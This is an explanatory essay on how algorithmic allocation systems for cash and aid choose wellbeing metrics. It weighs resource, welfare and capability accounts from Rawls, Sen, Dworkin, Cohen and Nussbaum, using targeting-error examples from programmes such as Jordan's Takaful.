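# Choosing wellbeing metrics for AI systems that allocate basic needs

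## What an allocation system measures, and three accounts of wellbeing

Governments and aid agencies rarely have enough cash, food, housing or care for everyone who needs it, and many now use allocation systems, software that ranks or selects people for these scarce benefits. An allocation system needs a wellbeing metric, a number that represents how well or badly off someone is. The metric could be income, an answer to a question about satisfaction with life, or a count of the things a household has to go without. The people who are worst off by one metric aren't always worst off by another, so the choice of metric partly determines who gets help.

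Cash transfers, the most familiar case, reached 1.36 billion people through 962 programmes in 2020, according to a count cited in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026). But the World Bank's *historic expansion in social protection in past decade* (2025) reports that three in four people in low-income countries have no social protection.

### One programme, step by step

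Suppose a ministry has money to pay one household in four. It first has to decide what counts as being badly off. Say it picks consumption, the value of what a household eats and uses, and compares it with the international poverty line of $3 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. In Ethiopia in 2015, about 33% of households fell below that line, so a programme covering 25% would leave out some poor households even if it made no mistakes in choosing recipients.

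The ministry also needs data, but nobody knows what most households consume. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) notes that surveys that measure consumption properly tend to cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's people. Surveying everyone would cost far too much, and families would have a reason to understate their consumption if the answer decided whether they received money. Field staff therefore use a short questionnaire about things they can see or check, such as housing materials and belongings. Even this costs a median of $13 per household in purchasing-power terms, and the typical registry built this way covers only 21% of a country's households. The system has no specific information about households that nobody has visited.

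The ministry then uses the small consumption survey, which contains both the easy questions and the hard one, to fit a formula that predicts consumption from the easy answers. This is called a proxy means test. Some programmes instead ask neighbours or village committees to name the poorest, which *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on modelling moral judgement in humanitarian aid, describes as trading accuracy for legitimacy.

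After that, ranking households and applying the cutoff are mechanical. If *x* is a household's answers, *f(x)* is its predicted consumption and *t* is the value that a quarter of households fall below, the household receives money when *f(x)* ≤ *t*. The budget sets *t*, and the poverty line is no longer part of the calculation.

Review comes last. It includes hearing grievances and appeals, and checking whether people who qualified some years ago still would. Sometimes it starts late. Ethiopia's rural safety net programme set up committees for grievances and appeals only in its third year, according to the World Bank handbook *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022).

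Jordan's Takaful programme, described in Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), follows roughly this sequence. Applicants fill in a questionnaire, and the National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, combines their answers with records from 37 government bodies. It screens out households that fail basic conditions, such as being headed by a Jordanian citizen. An algorithm then ranks the remaining households by income and wealth, which it estimates from 57 indicators. If a household declares an income higher than the estimate, the algorithm uses the declared figure. The agency pays households, starting with those ranked poorest, until the budget runs out.

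### Measure, rule and proxy

The statement "we help the poorest" combines three choices. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, takes two of them from political philosophy and criticizes computer scientists for tending to conflate them. The measure is the basis for comparing people, here consumption. The rule determines how to distribute the benefit given that comparison.

A toy economy from Grosh and colleagues illustrates the difference. Four of its ten people live below a poverty line of $20, on $6, $8, $11 and $15, and the government has $30 to give away. If the rule is to leave as few people as possible below the line, the cheapest way is to top up the three nearest to it, which costs $26 and leaves $4 for the person living on $6. If each dollar instead goes to whoever is poorest at that moment, all four end up on $17.50 and nobody crosses the line. Both rules use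 the same measure, data and budget.

Real programmes face the same choice with worse information. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* proves that when the planner sees only proxies, a transfer policy designed to cut the poverty rate can still favour households just under the poverty line. A policy designed to cut the poverty gap, the total amount by which people fall short of the line, gives poorer households at least as much as less poor ones. The conflict looks milder in practice. Across household surveys from 34 countries, policies designed to cut the gap reduced the poverty rate at no greater cost than policies designed to cut the rate.

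The rule also affects how a ministry should divide its budget between surveys and transfers. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash programme using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. When they counted the poor households reached, a typical programme, with data on 20% of households and payments for 5%, already divided its budget sensibly. They then used a standard formula that gives more weight to poorer recipients. With their weights, $100 counts about seven times as much for a household living on $500 a year as for one living on $1,000. Under this formula, the same programme should have paid for more surveys and fewer transfers, because telling the poor from the very poor was now worth the money.

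Besides the measure and the rule, someone must choose a proxy, the quantity recorded in place of the thing that matters. In the ministry's programme, the proxy is the roof. A proxy can misjudge individual households. Takaful's algorithm counts a car against an applicant, which seems reasonable as a sign of wealth. Mariam, who lives in one of the poorest villages in southern Jordan, told Human Rights Watch that her family used their car to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the diesel. The programme dropped the family in 2022, which she blamed on the car.

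*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that using proxies to bring extreme poverty (at the older line of $2.15 a day) down to 1% in those 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year. A planner who could see everyone's consumption could achieve the same reduction in the poverty gap for a quarter of that. But $211 billion is only 19% of the cost of paying everybody a basic income at the level of the line, so even inaccurate proxies save money compared with using none.

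### Exclusion and inclusion errors

An exclusion error leaves out someone whom the programme should help, and an inclusion error helps someone it should not. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual formulas:

exclusion error = poor households left out ÷ all poor households

inclusion error = non-poor households selected ÷ all households selected

The two fractions are easy to misread because they have different denominators. If 330 of 1,000 households are poor and 150 of 250 payments reach them, 180 poor households get nothing, and the exclusion error is 55% (180 of 330). The other 100 payments go to households above the poverty line, so the inclusion error is 40% (100 of 250). Perfect selection would reduce the inclusion error to zero, but the exclusion error would still be 24%, because there are 80 more poor households than payments.

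Actual error rates are high. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites results by Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle in which a basic proxy means test had an average exclusion error of about 72% and an inclusion error of about 37% across nine African countries. A study published by the Church of Sweden looked at programmes and registries aimed at the poorest 25% or less of their intended category, which is close to the ministry's case. The share of intended recipients they missed ranged from 44% for Brazil's Bolsa Família to 97% for a Rwandan programme that relied on community selection.

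Figures like these depend heavily on who the analyst thinks the programme should have covered. Grosh and colleagues give the example of Bolsa Escola, an earlier Brazilian programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. Its exclusion error was 74% when judged against all households below a common poverty line, but 51% when judged against the programme's own conditions, a lower income limit and a child aged 7 to 14. With the same change of criteria, the inclusion error rose from 25% to 41%, although the payments were the same. Calculating either error also assumes that the chosen measure is the right one. A man with a costly disability whose consumption is just above the line counts as an inclusion error if he receives money, even though a different measure might put him first.

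### Resources, welfare, capabilities

Philosophers have mostly argued about the measure, and their answers fall into three families. On a resource-based account, we should judge people's position by the means they hold. John Rawls, the best-known defender of this view, included rights, liberties and opportunities among these means, along with income and wealth, and called them primary goods. Allocation systems usually use a much narrower measure, such as consumption per person per day compared with the $3 line.

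A welfarist account looks at how well people's lives go from their own point of view, whether that means happiness, satisfaction or the fulfilment of their preferences. An allocation system based on this account might use a person's rating of their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. But economists who design cash programmes often write "welfare" when they mean consumption or income, so a "welfare ranking" in their papers is usually a ranking by resources.

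The capability account comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who set it out in a 1979 lecture, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. On this account, wellbeing depends on what people are able to do and be. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Sen's example of two people who own the same bicycle, when only the one with working legs can use it for transport. Even if the other person loves the bicycle, she still has no transport, so her satisfaction is no better a guide to what she can do than her possessions are. Conditions that change how much a person can do with a given resource, such as disability, climate or social custom, are called conversion factors.

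The multidimensional poverty index (MPI) is probably the statistic that capability theorists have influenced most. It adds up a household's weighted deprivations in health, education and living standards. The United Nations Development Programme's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* counts 1.2 billion people as poor in this sense, or 18.9% of the population of 108 countries.

But the MPI mostly records how people live, which is different from their capabilities. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished. In Sen's terms they have the same functioning, which is something a person actually does or is. Their capabilities differ, because the one who fasts could eat and the one who starves could not. A scale or a food diary would give the same reading for both. Telling them apart requires finding out what else each could have done, which is much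 harder to record on a form. Having a legal right doesn't show that a person can exercise it, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no means of getting there.

### Four tests for a metric

One test of a metric is whether people can game it, that is, change the measured number without changing the condition it is meant to show. Grosh and colleagues report that Kenyan villagers put off improving their roofs when they realised that the charity GiveDirectly was using satellite images of roofs to choose households. A family that does this looks poorer without necessarily being poorer, and it lives under a worse roof in the meantime. Choosing whole districts instead of households leaves less room for such tactics, but *What Would it Cost to End Extreme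 Poverty?* estimates that it makes cutting poverty 45% more expensive.

People sometimes report false numbers without trying to cheat. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop in Amman, told Human Rights Watch that he earned 250 dinars a month and spent more, with help from siblings abroad. Takaful's form accepted his application only after he lowered his expenses to match his income. The agency replied that declared expenses may exceed income by about 20%, but by either account he had to understate his spending.

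Dignity has two senses that matter when choosing a metric for allocation. As an outcome, dignity means being able to live among others without shame. What that requires varies from place to place, and Adam Smith observed that a country's customs help decide which goods count as necessities. As a process, dignity means being assessed and served without humiliation. Lundgard, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, warns that giving disabled people extra money can demean them if it comes with the suggestion that they are pitiful. The two senses can conflict, since a long questionnaire about shame might measure the outcome rather well but be miserable to answer.

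Paternalism is overriding people's own choices or judgements for their supposed good. It can begin before anyone receives a benefit, when an official decides which parts of a life to count. Nussbaum derives a list of central capabilities from the idea of human dignity. Sen refuses to fix such a list because he thinks the people concerned should settle what matters through public debate and democratic decisions. A metric based on functionings also risks classifying a person who chooses to fast as having a problem that someone should correct.

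Under what Lundgard calls the publicity criterion, people need to be able to read and verify the information behind a claim of injustice. Jordan's National Aid Fund declined to give Human Rights Watch the full list of its 57 indicators or their weights, which it described as internal and "constantly changing". A rejected applicant therefore cannot work out what counted against her. An agency could choose to publish the weights, though this would also tell applicants which answers to change. Defenders of resource-based measures argue that publication would not be enough for a metric that adjusts for each person's body and surroundings, because it needs so much private detail that outsiders can no longer verify it or compare one person with another. Capability theorists reply that a metric can be both sensitive to these differences and public.

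## Philosophical arguments: resources, welfare or capabilities

Rawls set the terms of this debate in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that a just society first secures equal basic liberties and then allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, a requirement he called the difference principle. To identify the worst off, he compared people's shares of primary goods rather than their happiness or satisfaction. He presumed that every rational person wants these goods, whatever their plans in life.

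### The case against measuring welfare

A planner who counts satisfactions only by their intensity has to count the enjoyment some people get from discriminating against others. Rawls objected that this enjoyment gives them no claim at all. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, showed that the objection works even on a weaker assumption. If pleasure in someone else's deprivation counts for less than an equally strong pleasure in a meal, the planner needs to know more than how much pleasure there is.

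The objection from expensive tastes has had more influence. Rawls imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equalising their satisfaction means paying the second person more. Rawls argued that people help form their own preferences, so it is reasonable to expect the wine lover to manage on an ordinary share.

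In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin turned this into a systematic case for equal resources. He described a wealthy father drawing up a will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with humble needs. If the father wants them to be equal in welfare, he leaves more to the blind child, which seems right, but he may also have to leave more to the playboy, which does not seem right.

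Dworkin also doubted that people's ratings of their own lives could guide redistribution. In his example, Jack and Jill have equal resources, good health and much the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack rates his life highly because he thinks any ordinary, busy life is valuable, while Jill gives hers a low rating because she thinks such lives amount to little. Dworkin saw no reason to take money from Jack to raise Jill's rating, since they differ in their philosophy and not in how their lives are going. An allocation system that ranked applicants by a 0-to-10 question about life satisfaction would put Jill first. Such ratings may still be useful, because Dworkin stipulated that Jack and Jill are otherwise alike, and a low rating from a real applicant may well reflect illness or debt. But the agency can't tell from the rating alone whether it reflects hardship or the applicant's philosophy.

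Dworkin proposed instead that shares are fair when nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle of resources to their own. He would reach that point by auctioning everything available, according to course notes from Pomona College. Later inequalities are acceptable if they come from choices, such as investing instead of consuming. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) attributes to him the wording that the distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Dworkin counted physical and mental powers among a person's resources, so he could compensate the blind child without compensating the playboy.

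### Sen's argument, step by step

Sen tested each measure on the same disabled person. He began with a planner who wants to maximize total welfare and so moves money to whoever would gain most from the next dollar, until everyone would gain equally. Suppose that person A, who has a disability, gets half as much welfare as person B from any given income. At equal incomes, A also gains less from an extra dollar, so the planner moves money from A to B. A then has less income than B, in addition to getting less welfare from the same income.

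To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose A gets √*x* units of welfare from an income of *x* dollars, B gets 2√*x*, and there is $100 to divide.

| What the planner does | A's income | B's income | A's welfare | B's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises total welfare | $20 | $80 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Equalises income | $50 | $50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Equalises welfare | $80 | $20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Sen argued that nothing in the theory guarantees that a maximising planner would help a disabled person first. He did not claim that every disabled person gains less from extra money. The first few hundred dollars may do more good for someone who lacks a wheelchair than for anyone else, and then the planner would help that person first. A defender of maximising could also stipulate that a dollar for A counts as more welfare because A's need is morally more important, but then the planner has settled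 who deserves priority before measuring anything.

Applying the difference principle to income leads to the second row. A and B hold the same goods, so A's disability gives A no claim to more. Rawls worried that hard cases like this distract our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving them out guarantees the opposite mistake. He added that needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so conversion factors affect nearly everyone. He saw valuing goods in themselves, rather than for what they do for people, as a kind of fetishism.

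Equalising welfare does help A, as the last row shows. Sen then supposed that A is cheerful, perhaps because of a jolly disposition, low aspirations or a religious belief in a reward in the next life. In the example, this could add 7.1 units to A's welfare at every income. A and B would then have equal welfare with $50 each, so a planner who wants equal welfare splits the money evenly. The maximising planner still gives A only $20, because being cheerful hasn't changed what A would gain from the next dollar. A still can't get around. Sen argued that if we think A has a claim to help anyway, the claim has to rest on what A is able to do, not on a shortage of welfare or goods. He called such abilities basic capabilities, and his examples included moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs and taking part in the life of the community.

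A better rule for distributing welfare would not solve the problem. Sen considered giving absolute priority to whoever has the least welfare. A planner who follows this rule prefers welfare levels of 3 and 2 to levels of 10 and 1, which seems too harsh on the person who drops from 10 to 3. A compromise with maximising total welfare might be less harsh, but both rules use only information about welfare, so a planner using any mixture of them would still overlook a disability that leaves welfare unchanged.

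The argument depends on accepting that A still has a claim even when cheerful. Sen defended this with the example, and someone who thinks that only experiences matter could reject it. The argument also does not settle how large the claim is. Sen admitted that combining several capabilities into one index is a serious problem, and that the weights will depend partly on each society's conventions. He presented basic capabilities as a partial guide to one part of morality. He noted that his criticisms of the other measures could be right even if this replacement were wrong.

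### Adaptive preferences and the welfarist reply

People who live with hardship for years may come to expect and want little. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences, and Sen's cheerful man is an early example. If the people who have been deprived longest report nearly the same satisfaction as everyone else, a ministry's system that ranks applicants by satisfaction will place them too far down the list.

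Welfarists can reply with an informed-preference view, which counts what people would want if they understood their situation and the alternatives, rather than what they want now. A mother who sees no point in schooling for her daughters because she has never met a woman who benefited from it might want it once she had. This reply works well when adaptation comes from ignorance, but less well for Sen's cheerful man, who knows that he can't get around.

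Welfarists have a better reply in the cheerful man's case, using the distinction that *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (G. A. Cohen, 1989) draws between welfare as enjoyment and welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. The man enjoys his life, but he would presumably still prefer to be able to get around. A survey about unmet preferences could detect this even if a question about happiness did not. The reply fails only if he has stopped wanting mobility at all. The welfarist must then either accept that he has no claim or say that he ought to want it.

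Correcting preferences, though, requires someone to judge what people would want with better information or higher expectations, which invites the charge of paternalism that critics also bring against lists of capabilities. The corrected measure may also closely resemble such a list, since the corrections would often add things like mobility, nutrition and schooling. Capability theorists face a similar problem. Lundgard notes that when people choose for themselves which capabilities matter, they may unconsciously play down the ones they have never had.

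### Arneson and Cohen on choice and luck

Cohen thought that expensive tastes were a good objection to equal welfare but a bad argument for equal resources. He thought the natural response was to ask where the taste came from. The philosopher Richard Arneson had developed this response into a theory of equal opportunity for welfare. On this theory, if people have the same opportunities and some of them gamble, or give up comfort for a cause, the resulting differences in welfare are not unjust. Dworkin's character Louis, who trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs, has no claim to extra money because he chose to develop the taste. Someone whose kidneys fail also needs far more money than others to reach an ordinary level of welfare, but does have a claim to it because they didn't choose the need.

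Cohen accepted the distinction between choice and luck but thought welfare was too narrow a measure. Dickens's Tiny Tim is disabled but happy, and likely to stay happy, yet egalitarians would give him a wheelchair regardless of how happy he is. Cohen thought resources alone were too narrow as well. He described a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Because the man is able to move, a strict resource theorist has no reason to pay for the medicine, and Cohen thought this was clearly wrong. Similarly, when poor people in Britain are cold in winter, their discomfort is itself a reason to help with the electricity bill, in addition to anything the cold stops them from doing.

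He therefore proposed equal access to advantage, which covers both resources and welfare. People have a claim when they could not have avoided a disadvantage and can't now overcome it. If they could overcome it with effort, they can ask for help with the cost.

The man with painful arms is perhaps the best reason to include feelings in a wellbeing metric. A resource theorist might say that he lacks a resource, the capacity to move his arms without pain. Cohen answered that this is a concern for welfare expressed in the language of resources. Capability theorists could similarly list freedom from pain as a capability. Doing so would be less of a problem for them, since nothing in Sen's lecture requires them to treat welfare as irrelevant.

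Cohen's proposal would be hard to administer because an agency would have to find out both how badly off someone is and why. He mentioned grumpy people, who need more than others to become even a little cheerful. Often nobody can tell whether they can help being grumpy. He also admitted that he had no systematic account of what counts as an advantage or how to compare people who lack different ones, and he wondered whether his view counted as a theory.

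Rawls has a related difficulty with responsibility. He refused to reward effort, arguing that nobody can separate what people achieve by trying from what they owe to good fortune. Cohen asked why people should then bear the full cost of tastes for which they are also only partly responsible. Dworkin later replied to critics like Cohen that a welfare view amended to exclude chosen tastes reduces to plain equality of welfare, as *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015) reports.

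Expensive tastes matter less for programmes that provide basic needs than the amount written about them suggests, because few people need food aid as a result of liking expensive food. Responsibility is a more realistic issue. One family may have lost its savings to gambling and another to a flood. Under Cohen's principle, only the second family has a claim of justice to compensation, although he left room for charity. An agency applying this principle would need a history of each household's decisions, and most programmes already struggle to establish household income.

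### Pogge's defence of resources

Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who defends Rawls's approach, thinks a society can meet special needs without changing its basic measure. As Lundgard reports the argument, the state can keep a simple public standard and run separate programmes that compensate people for disability, unemployment or old age. Pogge also holds that the difference principle needs a complete ranking of people, with meaningful distances between their positions. A measure of many separate capabilities may not produce such a ranking. If one applicant is better nourished and another is more mobile, nobody can say who is worse off without deciding how much nutrition and mobility each count.

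Pogge's solution suits an allocation system fairly well. An agency could rank households by consumption and pay a fixed supplement to those with a disabled member, and applicants could check both parts of the calculation. But someone has to set the supplement, and a sensible way is to find out how much more a disabled person must spend to get to work or run a home, which is information about conversion factors. The agency would collect this information from a sample when designing the programme, instead of from every applicant. That saves money and protects privacy but misses people whose costs are unusual.

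Capability theorists add that giving an individual more money can't remove every obstacle. A wheelchair user with a generous travel allowance still can't take the train if the station has no ramp. This is a strong argument for building the ramp, but a weaker one about cash programmes, which can't build ramps whatever they measure. A capability metric would at least show officials that the transfer hadn't solved the problem.

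### Carrying the debate over to machine learning

Lundgard organises this dispute around two criteria, publicity and sensitivity, and applies them to algorithms. A measure is public if people can check it, and sensitive if it registers the differences in people's bodies and circumstances that affect their wellbeing. Researchers in machine learning fairness often compare quantities such as a model's accuracy for different groups, and Lundgard argues that these quantities share the main features of resource measures. The table below gives the paper's scores, with the last row taken from a brief remark about welfare.

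| Kind of measure | Can it be a single number? | Is it a means to something else? | Is it sensitive? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Common machine-learning measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Welfare | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Lundgard supports the second row with two cases. In the first, a job platform tries to be fair by sending more online application tests to groups that face discrimination. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader, software that turns text into speech or braille, may receive a test that the software can't read. Counting the tests each group receives would not reveal this problem. In the second case, Hashimoto and colleagues applied Rawls's difference principle to the accuracy of a text-prediction system, training it to do as well as possible for the group it served worst. They wanted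 it to work better for speakers of African-American English. Lundgard notes that some speakers might welcome the better predictions, while others might find them stereotyping or insulting. The evaluation could not show how speakers felt, because the researchers recruited anonymous online workers and did not record whether any of them spoke African-American English.

The cases show that a number can improve without people's lives improving. They are weaker evidence that resources in particular are at fault, because the hiring case is a constructed example and the text-prediction case lacks evidence about what the speakers want. Lundgard also concedes that these measures are far narrower than Rawls's primary goods, and that Hashimoto and colleagues used the difference principle without the principles of liberty and opportunity that Rawls ranked above it. Lundgard concludes that Rawls's theory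 was misapplied here, and leaves open whether the theory itself is flawed.

The hiring case would also be an objection to any poor proxy, whichever account it came from. A capability measure has to use indicators too, and these can be as insensitive as a count of tests. For example, Lundgard suggests measuring whether applicants on the same platform can communicate directly with a human hiring agent by checking whether the platform has customer support. But customer support is a resource, and a deaf applicant might find that it operates only by telephone.

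The claim is more persuasive when applied to aid programmes in another way. Suppose an auditor finds that a cash programme has the same exclusion error for disabled and non-disabled people, and concludes that it treats both groups fairly. Because the programme defines poverty by consumption, the auditor never looks at disabled people who are just above the line but spend much of their money on care. The fairness check therefore misses the same needs as the consumption measure it relies on. The same check could be reasonable with a better definition of who is badly off.

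Two other entries in the table are open to doubt. The "Yes" for the sensitivity of welfare is hard to reconcile with Sen's cheerful man, whose disability does not affect his welfare. Lundgard is unsure about the publicity of capability measures and marks it "Yes?". Capability theorists defend the "Yes" by arguing that people should accept a measure that is somewhat harder to check if it does more to improve their capabilities, and that a measure becomes public in another sense when the people affected have chosen it democratically.

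Lundgard outlines a process for doing this. The people affected choose the relevant capabilities and an indicator for each. Designers may then convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 and average the results. Finally, they revise the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, and then raise the minimum. Written testimony does not have to be converted into numbers. This process would work for redesigning a hiring website, where everyone can benefit from the improvements. But a ministry that can pay only one household in four has to rank households, so it needs a weighted average, which loses much of the detail that made the measure sensitive.

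Democratic choice also doesn't satisfy the publicity criterion for a rejected applicant, who may have voted for the list of capabilities and still be unable to check why her neighbour scored lower. The "Yes?" therefore seems fair for a short list of observable indicators with published weights, but too generous for a measure that relies on testimony. Lundgard argues that the machine-learning industry can afford to do this properly, but that is little help to a ministry that struggles to pay for even a short questionnaire.

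### A welfarist framework for algorithms

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) starts from welfare instead. Its aim is for organisations to state openly the value judgements that usually go unnoticed in a system's technical details. Those involved first decide how to measure the benefit to the organisation and to the people it makes decisions about. They then decide which groups to compare, who within those groups has an equal claim, and whether to aim for equality, priority for the worst off or a minimum for everyone. Finally, they decide how much of its own benefit the organisation should give up for fairness.

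In their example of a bank deciding on loans, an applicant gains 10 points of utility by repaying a loan and loses 5 by defaulting. A refused applicant loses 1 point if they would have repaid and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of repayment, a loan is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to the applicant on average, and a refusal is worth −*p*. The loan is better for the applicant when *p* is above about 31%. The bank, which charges 10% interest and loses the whole loan in a default, makes money on average only when *p* is above about 91%. These thresholds depend on the chosen numbers. If defaulting took 20 points from the applicant instead of 5, the applicant's threshold would rise to about 65%.

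The choice of who has a claim matters even more. In the example, the stakeholders decide that only people who would repay have a claim to benefit, and measure fairness by the average utility of such people in whichever group, women or men, does worse. The fairness score therefore excludes the 5 points that defaulters lose. It reaches its maximum of 10 when everyone who would repay gets a loan, even if the bank also lends to many people whom the debt will harm. Hertweck and colleagues ran this example on German credit data, where most of the best available compromises between fairness and profit would have lost the bank money. They thought that a few of the profitable ones combined high scores for both women and men with a reasonable return.

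An aid agency would have to adapt the framework before using it to choose recipients, because the framework counts only the utility that people gain or lose through the decision and ignores how well off they already were. If a payment is worth 10 points to everyone, the framework gives no reason to prefer a starving applicant to a comfortable one. The agency could assign more points to payments for people in greater need, but it would then have to measure need separately, which was the original problem.

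Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge their framework's limits. Comparing wellbeing between people is difficult, and the framework relies on experts whose view of wellbeing may not match that of the people affected. It can't accommodate theories that reject patterns of distribution, such as Robert Nozick's view that holdings are just if people acquired them justly. It also includes only a sketch of how stakeholders should make the choices, and no principle for making the final trade-off between fairness and the organisation's interests.

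They also say that their approach is "welfarist throughout", which capability theorists would regard as a fault. But they define utility as what people have reason to desire, and they allow it to include autonomy and real freedoms if stakeholders can agree on how to measure them. Sen used "welfarism" for the view that we should judge a situation only by the utilities in it, by which he meant pleasure or the fulfilment of desires. He wrote that a calculation that also counted whether people were hungry, cold or oppressed would not be welfarist. By that definition, a version of the framework that scored people's real freedoms would be closer to his own position than to the one he attacked. Some disagreement would remain, since Sen holds that no welfarist framework can capture the value of people's agency, while the philosopher James Griffin treats agency as one element of wellbeing. Whichever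 view it took, an agency filling in the table of points would still have to decide how many points to give for being able to leave the house.

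## Philosophical arguments: dignity and paternalism

When an agency adopts a wellbeing metric, it decides for all applicants whether to rely on their own judgement, as a satisfaction score does, or on the judgement of whoever wrote the form, as a count of missing toilets does. Suppose an old man who lives in a damp room without a toilet tells a housing officer he is fine when she asks if he needs a better home. If she takes him at his word, he may get nothing because he has grown used to hardship. If she records him as badly housed anyway, she puts her judgement above his, and he may have meant what he said, since moving would take him away from neighbours he has known for forty years.

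### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, accepts that some of this judgement must come from outside. Unjust conditions often shape people's preferences, so she thinks a theory of justice must make some claims that don't depend on those preferences. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and arrives at ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

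The headings are broad. Bodily health includes adequate food and shelter. Affiliation includes "the social bases of self-respect and nonhumiliation", so an agency that feeds people but degrades them at the counter fails to provide something on the list. Control over one's environment includes freedom from unwarranted searches, which matters if officials inspect applicants' homes.

Nussbaum treats each capability as an entitlement up to some threshold. A society that leaves citizens below any of the ten thresholds is not fully just, however rich it is, and it can't make up for neglecting one capability by promoting another. A weighted index conflicts with her theory if it lets extra schooling offset hunger. She allows that governments may have to set priorities temporarily, but she doesn't say which, so the theory gives little guidance to a ministry with a limited budget. Ratti and Graves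 (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, add that it is unclear where her thresholds lie. Nussbaum also did not design the theory to rank households. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she explains that it sets out basic political entitlements and avoids comprehensive assessment of quality of life, even for comparisons.

Sen rejects "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He worries that a fixed list would be paternalistic and impose one view of the good life. He has used particular selections of capabilities in his own research, so he does not oppose lists as such.

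Nussbaum replies that freedom in general is too vague a goal. Some freedoms limit others, as when landowners' freedom to keep their estates blocks land reform that would help the poor. Some are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Riders might pay a lot for that freedom, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, yet she thinks only the vote is a matter of basic justice. Sen answered in a public discussion in 2001 that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because she thinks some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust by definition.

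She also doubts that local decisions are always safer. Many societies have regarded women's unequal rights as just, and a village meeting could decide that schooling for girls doesn't matter. Deferring to that decision would repeat the problem of adaptive preferences for a whole community. As a compromise, she justifies the list for every country but leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislature and courts.

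Sen's criterion also leaves open who judges what is valuable. He describes capabilities as the freedom to achieve what people "have reason to value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports three readings of this phrase. It may mean what someone has actually reasoned her way to valuing, what she would value after proper reflection or public debate, or what is objectively valuable whether she values it or not. The last reading gives an assessor at least as much authority as Nussbaum's list does. In practice somebody has to write the questions, so Sen and Nussbaum differ mostly over who writes them and how easily others can change them.

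### Whether a list leaves people a choice

Nussbaum's main defence against the charge of paternalism is that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. Her example is the Amish, a Christian group in the United States who think it wrong to take part in politics. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. On this view, her list of capabilities is paternalistic only in insisting that people have certain options.

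This argument defends a constitution well but an allocation system less well, because allocation systems mostly record functionings, which don't show whether someone refused a good or was deprived of it. If a form records only whether a household has electricity, a family that refuses it for religious reasons gets the same score as one that can't afford it.

Functionings can also make people look better off than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who can either take a job that pays for her children's food or stay at home to look after them, but not both. If she takes the job, a form may show a working parent with well-fed children and no apparent problem. Separate questions about food and work would not reveal that she lacks the freedom to both feed her children and look after them.

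An agency that counts a family's refusal of electricity as deprivation becomes paternalistic only when it overrides that choice, for example by insisting on wiring the house. It has a reason to insist if it must report fewer unelectrified homes each year. If it gives the family cash instead, it may waste money, but it doesn't override anyone's choice.

The agency could instead ask people why they go without. Sen suggested counting "refined functionings", which describe both what people do and what alternatives they had. A form might count a lack of meat only when the household says it can't afford any. But officials can't easily check this, and someone who has rarely eaten meat may say she doesn't care for it. The officer then has the same difficulty as with the old man's damp room.

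The defence is unnecessary for people who can't make the relevant choices, such as small children and people with advanced dementia. Most people think that families and governments should make sure these groups are actually well fed and healthy, so weighing a child raises few worries about paternalism, even though weight is a functioning.

### What applicants have to reveal

Finding out why people go without takes more questions, and those questions can be humiliating. Jonathan Wolff (1998) made this point in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* against luck egalitarianism, the family of theories, including Dworkin's and Cohen's, on which people deserve compensation for bad luck but not for their choices. He imagined someone who is unemployed when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for help, she has to show that she tried to find work and failed because she lacked talent. She must admit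 this to herself and then convince an official of it. Wolff called this a "shameful revelation" and thought that even an ideally egalitarian society would have reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

He also argued that people may feel distrusted when they constantly have to justify their claims. In *Making social shame visible*, Pinzani and Piroli call tests of unemployed people's willingness to work "institutional humiliation", because such tests end up blaming unemployed people for their situation. They connect dignity to a person's status as a citizen, so on their account an official can violate it while paying the correct amount.

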